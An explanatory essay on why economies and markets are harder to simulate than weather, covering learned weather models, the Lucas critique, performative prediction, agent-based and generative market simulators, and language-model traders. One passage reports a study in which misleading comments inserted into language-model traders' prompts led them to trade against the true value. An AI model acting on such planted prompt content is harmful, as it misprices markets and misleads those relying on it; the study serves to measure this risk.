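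If the software behind a 3D tour of the warehouses calculates sales from total stock, it will predict 100 units a week whichever warehouse the manager closes. The manager may still find the tour, with its moving forklifts and workers, more convincing than two sales rates on a sheet of paper.

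## Why are markets harder to simulate than weather?

Weather is chaotic, but learned simulators now predict it well enough for hurricane forecasters to rely on them. Air follows the same physical laws whatever anyone predicts or decides, but traders, shoppers and firms react to predictions and policies. A simulator that fits their past behaviour can therefore fail as soon as somebody acts on its predictions.

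### Why weather forecasts run out

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows roughly exponentially. If the error starts at $\delta$ and grows at a rate $\lambda$, it reaches $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ after a time $t$. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, $\Delta$, so it lasts for about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

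Suppose errors double every day and a half, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.46 per day. If the starting temperatures are wrong by 0.1 degrees and the user can tolerate an error of 3 degrees, the forecast is useful for 7.4 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend that to 12.3 days. Each further tenfold improvement would also add only about five days, because the gain is always $\ln 10/\lambda$.

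The smallest disturbances in the atmosphere grow fastest and then spread to larger scales. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and many believe it limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days, and they question whether two weeks is a hard limit. They adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model, until the forecasts best matched the weather that followed. This cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts still had some skill after 30 days.

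Nobody could forecast this way in practice, because the adjustments require knowing the future weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. Still, the result suggests that knowing the current weather more accurately could extend forecasts beyond two weeks.

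Learned weather models also seem to avoid some of the error growth. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that these models lack the butterfly effect, and attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. The version of Pangu-Weather that moves ahead 24 hours per step made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with 2.0 days for the version that moves one hour per step. With coarser data, a model can learn the average influence of the small processes without simulating their rapidly growing errors.

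### Hurricanes in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which learned from nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and records of almost 5,000 storms. Each forecast simulates up to 15 days and takes less than a minute to compute. The company now runs 1,000 forecasts for each storm to estimate how likely dangerous winds are in each place. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Google DeepMind equates this gain to about a decade of progress.

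The model has also forecast storms well in real time. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. Its forecasts of wind strength were only about as good as the official ones, and worse than those from a method that combines several models and corrects their biases.

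An outside comparison supports the results on storm paths. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau and Renard (2026) tested FGN, the Google DeepMind design behind these forecasts, against the European weather centre's physics-based forecasts. FGN gave better probabilities for a storm's location in 90% of the 2025 storms they evaluated. They found it still had weaknesses in forecasting storm strength and in how widely its simulated scenarios differed.

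In early October 2026, conventional models first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Google DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

Human forecasters still decide how to use these predictions. Dan Brown, who runs operations at the hurricane centre, told the news agency AFP that a single model's projected path can change wildly from one run to the next. His specialists blend several models and check them against live aircraft and satellite data. Brown also pointed out that physics-based models created the baseline on which the AI models trained (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026).

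Weather records are good data for training a simulator. A storm in the Pacific follows the same physics as one in the Atlantic, so a model can learn about a rare event in one region from similar events elsewhere. Forecasters can also check every forecast against the real weather within days. Most importantly, publishing a forecast doesn't change the weather, so Hurricane Isaias would have reached Florida even if every forecaster had predicted Louisiana.

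### People change their rules when policy changes

The economist Robert Lucas explained in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) why models that forecast well can lead to bad policy advice. Economists at the time fitted equations to past behaviour, then changed the policy in those equations to predict the effect of a new one. Lucas objected that the equations describe how people acted under the old policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect a government to do, so a new policy can change the equations themselves. This is known as the *Lucas critique*.

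One of his examples was a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms have a reason to buy sooner if they expect the credit to end soon, but not if it is permanent. A model fitted to firms' behaviour under one policy will therefore mispredict their behaviour under the other, even if the credit is the same size.

The same thing can happen in a shop. Suppose it sells 100 units a week at 10 each, and each unit costs it 5. Occasionally it holds a surprise sale at 8, and sells 200 units that week. A simulator fitted to these records would predict the following profits if the shop held a sale every fourth week:

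| Policy over four weeks | Full-price sales | Discounted sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sale | 400 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Regular sale, as simulated | 300 | 200 | 2,100 |
| Regular sale, if 30 customers a week wait for it | 210 | 290 | 1,920 |

The simulator correctly predicts the effect of surprise sales. But once sales become regular, some customers learn to wait for them, and the result is a loss of 80 instead of the predicted gain of 100. More records of surprise sales would not correct the prediction, because nobody in those weeks knew that a sale was coming.

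Governments faced a larger version of this problem. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But workers and firms that expect inflation build it into their wages and prices. In the 1970s, many countries had high inflation and high unemployment at once.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and how they form expectations, then calculate how they would respond to the new policy. Economists who took up this approach often assumed that people make the best possible use of the information they have. The simulator then depends on that assumption, which is also hard to check. The critique also doesn't show how much behaviour will change in a given case. For example, a shop's customers will probably never notice if it orders stock in larger batches.

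### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change people's behaviour even when no policy changes. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) gives the examples of traffic forecasts, which can change the routes people drive, and share price forecasts, which can change what traders buy.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gave the effect a mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution $D$, and training looks for the model $\theta$ with the smallest average error on it. When predictions are *performative*, publishing them changes the data, so the distribution becomes $D(\theta)$. The quantity to minimise is then the average error on the data that the model itself brings about:

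$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(Z;\theta)\bigr],$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one data point $Z$.

Forecasters who overlook this effect will find that their model no longer fits, and will fit it again to the new data. Suppose a bank publishes a forecast $\theta$ of a share price, and traders react so that the average price becomes $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. The number $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly they react. If the bank then makes the latest average price its next forecast, the forecasts follow

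$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 10 + \varepsilon\theta.$$

The table starts from a forecast of 10.

| Forecast | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 15 | 22 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Fifth | 19.4 | 74.4 |
| Eventually | 20 | grows without limit |

With the weaker reaction, each correction is half as large as the last, and the forecast settles at $10/(1-0.5) = 20$. The stronger reaction makes each correction 20% larger than the last, so the forecast never settles. *Performative Prediction* proves that refitting converges quickly if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the error function is suitably smooth and curved. In this example, refitting converges only if $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1.

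A forecast that has settled can also mislead. The bank predicts 20 and the average price is 20, so its record looks perfect, even though the forecast itself causes half of that price. The bank can't discover this from data in which the forecast is always 20. It could find out by publishing a different number, but that would mean experimenting on its customers.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the settled forecast can be less accurate than the best available forecast by an arbitrarily large amount. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, and higher forecasts also make prices more volatile, with a standard deviation equal to half the forecast. At a forecast of 20, the average price is also 20 but the standard deviation is 10, so the mean squared error is 100. At a forecast of 10, the average price is 15 and the standard deviation is 5, so the mean squared error is $5^2 + 5^2 = 50$. A forecaster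 judged only on accuracy would do better by publishing a number that is too low, because a lower forecast makes prices less volatile.

In financial markets, a forecast can also become wrong because traders believe it. If enough traders expect a share to rise from 100 to 110 on Friday, they will buy it now, and the price will rise before Friday. A simulator that replays old prices misses this reaction, because the recorded prices stay the same when a new buyer enters the market.

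### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

Instruments can measure the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity that a weather model needs, but much of what drives a market is in people's heads. The economist Friedrich Hayek centred his argument against central planning on this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The statistics a planner can collect leave out what people know about their own circumstances, such as a shipping agent's knowledge of which vessels are about to sail half empty.

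Hayek's best-known example is tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises, and manufacturers thousands of miles away start to use less of it. They can respond to the price without knowing why tin became scarce. But the price doesn't record the cause, so a simulator fitted to tin prices gets the same data whether a mine has closed or demand has grown, though the two could have very different effects later.

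In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that economists often can't measure what their theories treat as important, while physicists usually can. He warned that economists may instead treat as important whatever they can measure. He compared the problem to predicting a ball game between evenly matched teams. Someone who knew each player's attention, eyesight and physical condition at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can collect those facts. An expert who knows the rules can still predict the general pattern of play, and Hayek thought economists could make similar predictions about markets.

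Companies now record far more than they did when Hayek wrote, so some of this knowledge has become data. A payment company can watch spending change by the hour, and Alibaba's ordering agent takes account of social-media trends. But some gaps would remain even with more sensors. A supplier may not know the lowest price she would accept until a rival makes an offer. People also hide information that others could use against them. A fund that plans to sell a large block of shares will split the order into small pieces so that other traders don't notice.

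### One history fits many models

Suppose a country has always cut taxes and interest rates at the same time, and each time the economy grew by an extra 3%. One model attributes 2 points of that growth to taxes and 1 to interest rates. Another reverses the figures. Both fit the record perfectly, and so does any other split that adds up to 3. But they predict different growth if the government cuts only taxes.

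The simulator of the two warehouses' total stock had the same weakness. A company can find out which model is right by moving some stock, but a country can't test models of its economy this way because it has only one economy and can't repeat a year.

Weather and markets each have only one history, but the weather's contains thousands of storms that all follow the same physical laws. The United States has had about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. They had different causes, and the country's banks, industries and laws changed between them. A simulator with hundreds of adjustable behaviours can easily fit a dozen recessions, so a good fit is weak evidence that it has the right behaviours.

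Economists can sometimes separate the explanations without running an experiment. If one region cuts taxes and a similar neighbouring region doesn't, the difference in how their economies then change is evidence of the tax cut's effect. Such comparisons work best for local effects. If every region cut taxes at once, interest rates and the exchange rate might change, and a comparison between two regions wouldn't show the effects of those changes.

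### The case for simulating economies anyway

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has argued that simulation could give economics the repeated experiments it lacks. With an accurate simulator of a country, researchers could run the same year a thousand times with different interest rates, changing one thing at a time as they do in a laboratory.

Hassabis has a similar plan for biology. The interview *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) discusses a virtual cell on which scientists would run experiments much faster than in a laboratory, using the laboratory only to confirm the results. Hassabis suspects that AI can learn most natural systems because they have stable structures that evolved and lasted. He also says that present methods suit problems with a huge space of possibilities, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear quantity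 to maximise or minimise.

An economy offers a huge space of possibilities, but the other two conditions, enough data and a clear objective, are harder to meet. There is plenty of data on prices and purchases, but very little on how people respond to policies that no government has tried. Forecasts can be scored by their error, whereas people disagree about what an economic policy should maximise. Researchers can also check a virtual cell against real cells, and can grow as many as they need. Without such checks, running an economic simulator a thousand times would measure its behaviour precisely but reproduce its mistakes.

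A simulated social network shows why such checks matter. Researchers at Stanford Graduate School of Business used language-model agents to repeat a Facebook experiment that had shown users a message about an election. The message's effect on users who saw only their friends' related posts was much smaller in the simulation than on Facebook. Shirani, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have deeper connections with friends and family than the simulated users had.

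J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist who turned to economics, makes a more developed case in *Making Sense of Chaos* (2024). He argues for agent-based models, which simulate an economy from the bottom up as many interacting households, firms and banks. Each follows its own rule, often a rule of thumb. Farmer thinks computers are now fast enough, and records of firms and households detailed enough, to fit such models to real economies. These models can also partly answer the Lucas critique, because the simulated households and firms can adapt when a policy changes, though they will adapt correctly only if the modeller has given them realistic ways of learning.

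Farmer and his colleagues tested a related model during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Forecasting the Propagation of Pandemic Shocks with a Dynamic Input-Output Model* (2022), by Pichler, Pangallo, Farmer and others, describes their simulation of British industries. Each simulated industry needed workers, customers and supplies from other industries, and could run down its stocks for a while if deliveries stopped. The team asked industry analysts which supplies each industry could not do without. A steelmaker, for example, has to stop without iron ore but can carry on for months without management consultants.

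In May 2020, the model predicted that British output in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official estimate, published later, was a fall of 22.1%. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30%, and the median forecast among other institutions and financial firms was 16.6%.

The forecast was impressive because it was made in advance, during an event with no close precedent in the records. But it was only one forecast, in conditions that suited the model. The government had announced which activities had to stop, so the researchers knew much of the initial shock, and firms had little time to change how they worked. The model simulated whole industries instead of individual firms and households, so its success is only indirect evidence for Farmer's larger plan.

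*Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (2023), by Poledna, Miess, Hommes and Rabitsch, provides more direct evidence. They simulated the Austrian economy with millions of households, firms and other actors, and fitted the model to national accounts, census data and business records. On data not used to fit it, its forecasts of quantities such as growth and inflation were competitive with those of standard economic models. This shows that simulating an economy from individual actors need not make forecasts worse. The individual behaviours could still be wrong, because errors in many of them could cancel out in the national totals.

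### Forecasting an event and predicting an intervention

AI systems have recently become very good at forecasting events, including economic ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares them with professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The result in spring 2026 was similar, but a year before that, the professionals had led by 20 points. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and which no AI had won before.

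A forecaster as good as these could tell a central bank how likely unemployment is to rise and still give it bad advice. Suppose the outlook is bad in half of all quarters, and the bank cuts interest rates in most of those quarters but in few of the others.

| Outlook | How often the bank cuts rates | Unemployment rises after a cut | Unemployment rises without a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90% | 70% | 90% |
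| Good | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A rate cut makes rising unemployment less likely whatever the outlook. But overall in the record, unemployment rises after 64% of cuts and in only 27% of quarters without one, because most cuts happen when the outlook is already bad. A forecaster who knows only that the bank has cut rates should therefore expect unemployment to rise. If the bank concluded that its cuts cause unemployment and stopped making them, the share of quarters with rising unemployment would increase from 45.5% to 55%.

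The forecaster's figure is $P(\text{rise} \mid \text{cut})$, the chance of a rise given that a cut has happened. The bank needs $P(\text{rise} \mid do(\text{cut}))$, the chance of a rise if it makes a cut regardless of the outlook, which is 40%, the average of 70% and 10%. The bank can calculate this only because the table separates good and bad outlooks. Data from a real economy may omit some of the reasons for past cuts. The calculation also assumes that households and firms would behave the same way under the new policy, which the Lucas critique gives reason to doubt.

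Forecasting contests can't easily test this second kind of prediction. A question such as "If the bank cuts rates in March, will unemployment rise by June?" has an answer only if the bank makes the cut, and then nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A forecaster can therefore build an excellent record on such questions by judging what a cut reveals about the economic outlook, without knowing how the cut affects unemployment.

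A forecast of a hurricane's path is often enough for a mayor deciding whether to evacuate a town, because moving the residents won't change the path. Prediction with learned weather models is harder when people change the atmosphere, for example by adding greenhouse gases. Hassanzadeh and colleagues note that simplified learned models with missing variables have failed to reproduce how a system responds to an outside influence, and they advise caution in using such models to project climate change.

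## How closely do simulated markets match real ones?

Simulated markets reproduce many of the statistical patterns of real ones, but recent simulators have reacted wrongly to large orders. This matters when training an agent to trade in a simulator, because the agent's own orders move the price.

### From orders to prices

Most stock exchanges use a *limit order book*, a list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell and how many shares they want to trade. A small one might look like this:

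| Buyers offer | Shares wanted | Sellers ask | Shares for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 150 | 10.01 | 100 |
| 9.98 | 300 | 10.02 | 200 |
| 9.96 | 400 | 10.05 | 300 |

The mid-price, halfway between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller asks, is 10.00. If somebody buys 250 shares immediately, the exchange fills the order from the cheapest sellers first. The buyer gets 100 shares at 10.01 and 150 at 10.02, an average of 10.016. The cheapest remaining seller asks 10.02, so the mid-price rises to 10.005.

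An order's *market impact* is its effect on the price. Part of it is mechanical, as in this example, and the rest comes from other traders' reactions. Some sellers may cancel their offers because they suspect the buyer knows something they don't, and new sellers may arrive because the price has gone up.

A simulator can match orders correctly by following the exchange's rules, but it needs a model of the other traders to predict how they will react. *Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (2024) points out that replaying recorded orders can't show these reactions.

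### Three ways to simulate the traders

The oldest method gives each simulated trader a rule. In the Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market, a model from the 1990s, the programmers fixed how traders learned, and the traders' forecasting rules then evolved. A common later design, by Chiarella and Iori, also fixes the forecasting rule. Each trader expects a return of

$$r = \frac{w_f F + w_c C + w_n N}{w_f + w_c + w_n},$$

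where $F$ is the return if the price moves back towards the share's underlying value, $C$ is the return if the recent trend continues, and $N$ is random noise. Suppose a trader's weights are 10, 1.5 and 1, and the three returns are +4%, −2% and +1%. The trader expects a return of about 3% and will tend to buy. ABIDES, a simulator that researchers often use to train trading agents, also builds its market from many interacting traders.

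Generative models learn from recorded orders instead. *MarS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator from Microsoft Research Asia in which one network predicts the next order, much as a language model predicts the next word. The researchers trained this network on 32 billion tokens, each representing one order and the state of the order book before it. Another network predicts the general pattern of orders in the next minute. A simulated clearing house matches the generated orders with any that the user adds. The updated book feeds into the next prediction, so the user's orders can change how the simulated market behaves.

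Language models can also simulate individual traders. Each model receives recent prices, its holdings and perhaps some news, then outputs its trades. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) lists several such simulators, including TwinMarket, which adds a social network, and MarketSim, which puts 15,000 traders in one market.

### Why realistic prices are weak evidence

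Researchers usually check a simulated market against *stylised facts*, statistical patterns found in many real markets. One is *fat tails*, meaning extreme price moves are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Under a bell curve, a daily fall of five standard deviations would happen about once in 14,000 years, but stock markets have had several in the past fifty years. Another is *volatility clustering*, the tendency of large moves in either direction to follow other large moves. MarS reproduces volatility clustering and two other patterns, and its developers evaluated it on eleven more.

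Passing this test is weak evidence that simulated traders behave like real ones, because very different mechanisms can pass it. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (Ishbulatov, 2026) reviews several. The Santa Fe market produced fat tails from traders' evolving forecasts. Lux and Marchesi got fat tails and volatility clustering from traders who switch between trading on the share's underlying value and on other signals. Cont and Bouchaud showed that herding can amplify price swings without any news. These models could all produce realistic price charts and still predict different effects from a new tax on trading.

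The test does rule out some models. For example, simulated traders who place random orders within a budget can make a market efficient, but they don't reproduce fat tails or volatility clustering.

The standard for judging a simulated market realistic can also be very low. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) started with 1,000 simulated traders who followed Chiarella and Iori's rule, then replaced up to five of them with hybrids. In each hybrid, the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses whether to buy or sell, but fixed rules set the order's price and size because language models can be unreliable with numbers. The researchers compared 500 simulated days with records of 18 Japanese stocks.

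| Measure | Real stocks | No hybrids | Five hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis (higher means more extreme moves) | 7.85 | 5.11 | 5.87 |
| Correlation between sizes of moves one minute apart | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Correlation between sizes of moves ten minutes apart | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between size of move and trading volume | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Both simulated markets passed on every measure because the test required only that each number be positive. But volatility clustering had almost vanished after ten minutes, and trading volume was only weakly related to price moves.

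The hybrids were meant to add another pattern found in real markets, where shares tend to earn less after their price has been close to its all-time high. In the Japanese data, being ten percentage points closer to the high went with a return 0.7 points lower over the next ten days. The simulation showed almost no effect without hybrids and an effect of 1.3 points with five hybrids. However, the standard deviation across the five runs was 1.9 points, so the average could easily be due to chance. The hybrids' trades are better evidence that the language model behaved as intended. In one run, they sold 291 times and bought 102 times when the price was at a new high.

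### How the market reacts to a large order

A trader who wants to buy a large number of shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders. Studies of real markets have found that the total impact roughly follows a *square-root law*:

$$I = \sigma\, Y \sqrt{Q/V}.$$

Here $I$ is the change in price, $\sigma$ the share's daily volatility, $Q$ the size of the whole purchase, $V$ the day's trading volume, and $Y$ a number around 0.5. If the volatility is 2%, buying 1% of the day's volume raises the price by about 0.1%. Buying four times as much raises it by about 0.2%. Once the buying stops, the price loses about a third of the rise fairly soon and about half eventually.

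Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, tested whether generative models reproduce this behaviour. They used five neural networks that generate order-book messages, and five US stocks:

1. Give the network a stretch of real messages and let it continue.
2. Insert 100 buy orders of typical size, spaced so that they make up about 10% of immediate trades. Do the same with sell orders, and take half the difference between the two price changes, which cancels any general drift.
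3. Repeat this with the network "blind" to the inserted orders. They still remove shares from the book, but the network generates messages as if they had never arrived. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the impact comes from the network's reaction.
4. In separate runs, insert ten orders, stop, and see whether the price recovers.

The orders had an impact in all 25 combinations of network and stock, and it was at least three times as large when the network's input included them. The networks had therefore learned that orders provoke reactions, though they were trained only to predict the next piece of a message. But the reactions were unrealistic, as the results for the chipmaker AMD show. The exponent in the table is the power of $Q/V$, which is 0.5 for a square root.

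| Simulator | Distance from real message stream | Exponent | $Y$ | Final impact as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real markets | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | about 0.67 |
| Replay of real messages | 0.060 | none | none | none |
| Replay with a written recovery rule | 0.041 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Mamba3 | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 1.16 |
| Mamba3-4k | 0.128 | 0.93 | 8.38 | 1.36 |
| GDN | 0.139 | 0.90 | 8.57 | 0.88 |
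| S5-120M | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 1.19 |
| S5-4k | 0.171 | 0.79 | 4.00 | 1.15 |

The networks' values of $Y$ were 4 to 17 times too high. They were higher still, at 12 to 50, for Electronic Arts, the only stock missing from the training data. After the inserted orders stopped, the price of AMD kept moving in the same direction in four of the five networks. It fell back in the fifth, GDN, but GDN's prices also drifted strongly without inserted orders.

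Realism scores did not reliably predict these errors. On AMD, the three networks with the most realistic messages had the least accurate impact exponents, and plain replay scored better for realism than any of the networks but produced no impact. The relationship between realism and impact error varied between stocks, so Nigmatulin and colleagues recommend measuring impact separately.

An agent trained in one of these networks would pay far too much for large orders. It would also have little reason to wait between small ones, because the price would not recover in the meantime. Nigmatulin and colleagues conclude that the networks are unsuitable for training agents to carry out large trades. They suspect the networks' memory is too short to include the price from before the purchase began. The AMD test ran for about 40,000 messages, while the networks had been trained to use 500 or 4,000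 at a time. The longer memory didn't solve the problem, though it was still far shorter than the purchase.

The test covered one month of data and one trading speed, and it did not include MarS. The MarS paper had reported a response shaped like the square-root law, but its experiment didn't separate the mechanical impact from the simulated traders' reactions.

Predictions over shorter periods look more promising. *Repurposing Deep Limit Order Book Forecasting for Scenario-Conditioned Market Impact Modeling* (Linna, Baltakys and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained network's price forecasts before and after adding order-book messages. When neutral scenarios were excluded, the predicted direction matched historical outcomes 97.2% of the time. However, the news that prompted a real order may also have moved the price, so this agreement doesn't isolate the order's effect.

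### Language models that price too well

Human traders often create bubbles in laboratory markets, even when they can calculate what the asset is worth. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) repeated one such experiment with language models. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each of 30 periods, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earned 5% interest. At the end, each share could be exchanged for 14 units. A share was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equalled the interest on 14 units of cash.

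Each simulated market had 20 copies of one language model. The table compares the typical error in the market price with the error of the average price across 19 human markets. The typical errors are calculated from the study's mean squared errors.

| Traders | Typical error, for a share worth 14 |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
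| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People | 20.7 |

Some models still produced patterns seen in human markets. Grok-2 and Mistral Large traders formed small bubbles that burst, and prices among GPT-3.5 traders rose steadily without a crash. One of three markets that mixed all six models had a bubble. Henning and colleagues warn against using such markets in place of human data. For example, a market of Claude 3.5 Sonnet traders would be a poor place to test a rule against bubbles, because it would produce almost none.

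Newer models don't all behave this way. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 language models in a different experiment, in which six participants forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. The forecasts determine the price:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}.$$

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts the asset's underlying value of 60, and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100, so a forecast that is too high nearly comes true. This is an example of performative prediction. In the original experiment with human participants, five of six markets formed bubbles, with prices many times the underlying value.

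Prices stayed at or near 60 in markets made up of Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. Markets of five other models formed bubbles, four of them every time, and markets of another seven did neither. Qwen3-14B came fairly close to the human results for overpricing and how often bubbles formed. But its bubbles grew for about 7 periods and took about 9 to lose half their height, while bubbles in human markets grew for about 16 and took about 3. A simulator could therefore produce about the right number of bubbles and still be badly wrong about how much time investors have to sell.

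Putting different models in the same market made the outcome much less predictable. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with the same six models, and bubbles formed in about half of them, although only two of the models formed bubbles on their own. In another test, Gemini 3 Flash forecast prices alongside five copies of Qwen3-14B. It first based its forecasts on the underlying value, then switched to anticipating the others' forecasts, which earned it more and made prices more volatile. Testing each model separately would not have revealed this.

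### Giving traders human habits

Researchers can try to make language models act more like people by describing a personality in the prompt. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* with 32 simulated traders, who traded five US stocks over 253 trading days, using 2024 data. Every ten days, each trader could switch between trading on company accounts and trading on price trends. The prompts assigned each of four tendencies to half the traders, and the researchers tested whether traders with a given tendency switched as financial theory predicts.

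| Tendency in the prompt | Expected behaviour | Models that showed it, out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Keep the same style after a loss | 4 |
| Herding | Switch to the more popular style | 1 (Qwen) |
| Sensitivity to relative wealth | Switch to the style that has earned more | 1 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Sensitivity to mispricing | Return to company accounts when prices look wrong | 0 |

The two isolated successes are weak evidence, since both only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance and the study ran 16 such tests. A simple rule-based model showed all four behaviours, which confirms that the test can detect them, but the model's rules were themselves drawn from financial theory. The simulator also used recorded prices that the traders' orders could not move, so the study could not test whether these behaviours would produce realistic prices.

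Prompts can also make simulated traders more biased than people. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) measured how heavily language models weigh losses against equal gains. People typically weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily. The models weighed them 1.12 to 1.90 times as heavily without a biased personality, and up to 3.00 times with a loss-averse one. Models given a personality prone to herding followed the crowd 90% of the time, compared with 65% to 75% for people in experiments. A designer can therefore adjust the prompt until the traders match a known human figure, but the traders may still not behave like people in situations where human behavior hasn't been measured.

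### When agreement becomes a risk

Real markets increasingly include language models, so how these models behave as a group matters even where they behave differently from people. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120, then fell to 90. The researchers varied the share of traders that were language models, and the rest traded at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it.

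When the language models received a roughly accurate estimate of the value, the price followed the true value more closely as they made up more of the market. With only language models in the market, the average error was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively when the price was wrong.

The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's prompt in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The error now rose with the share of traders that were language models, reaching five to seven times the baseline when every trader was one. After the true value jumped, many of the models sold when they should have bought. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders and 54% of Haiku's pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

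The same agreement that corrected prices in the first experiment distorted them in the second. If $N$ traders each make errors with variance $s^2$, and the correlation between any two traders' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,s^2}{N} + \rho\, s^2.$$

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. In a separate test of seven language models on 64 trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues removed the part of each decision that responded to mispricing and compared the remainders. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for a single model and at least 0.010 for a group of any size. The remainders were more correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Using models from several providers may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

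The evidence that better models create more risk is limited. The seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs, and the experiment with false comments used three models. The comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so part of the result comes from the traders following instructions. In a real market, other investors could profit by betting against a shared mistake, but in the simulated market only random traders opposed it.

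### Do trading skills learned in simulation work on real exchanges?

Most studies that train trading agents in simulation concern *execution*, the task of buying or selling a large number of shares cheaply. The usual benchmark, TWAP (time-weighted average price), trades equal amounts at regular intervals. In *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), trained agents beat TWAP by up to 20% of a tick, the smallest allowed step in price. *Optimal Execution with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports significant gains over TWAP in three of four simulated markets. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) compares its agent with standard strategies over 20,000 simulated episodes. All these results come from tests in simulated markets.

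Some studies use real data but don't trade on a real exchange. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (2023) built its simulator from order-book records of 100 Chinese stocks, with delays and an assumed temporary market impact. An earlier study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues (2006) used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq records, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as a confirmed field deployment because the tests used historical data instead of live trades. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trained agents in ABIDES, acknowledges that policies trained in simulators often perform poorly in the real world.

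None of these studies measured how a simulator-trained policy performed on a live exchange, so they don't show how large the sim-to-real gap is for trading. Public evidence is therefore very limited. Firms may have better evidence, but they have good reason to keep a profitable method secret.

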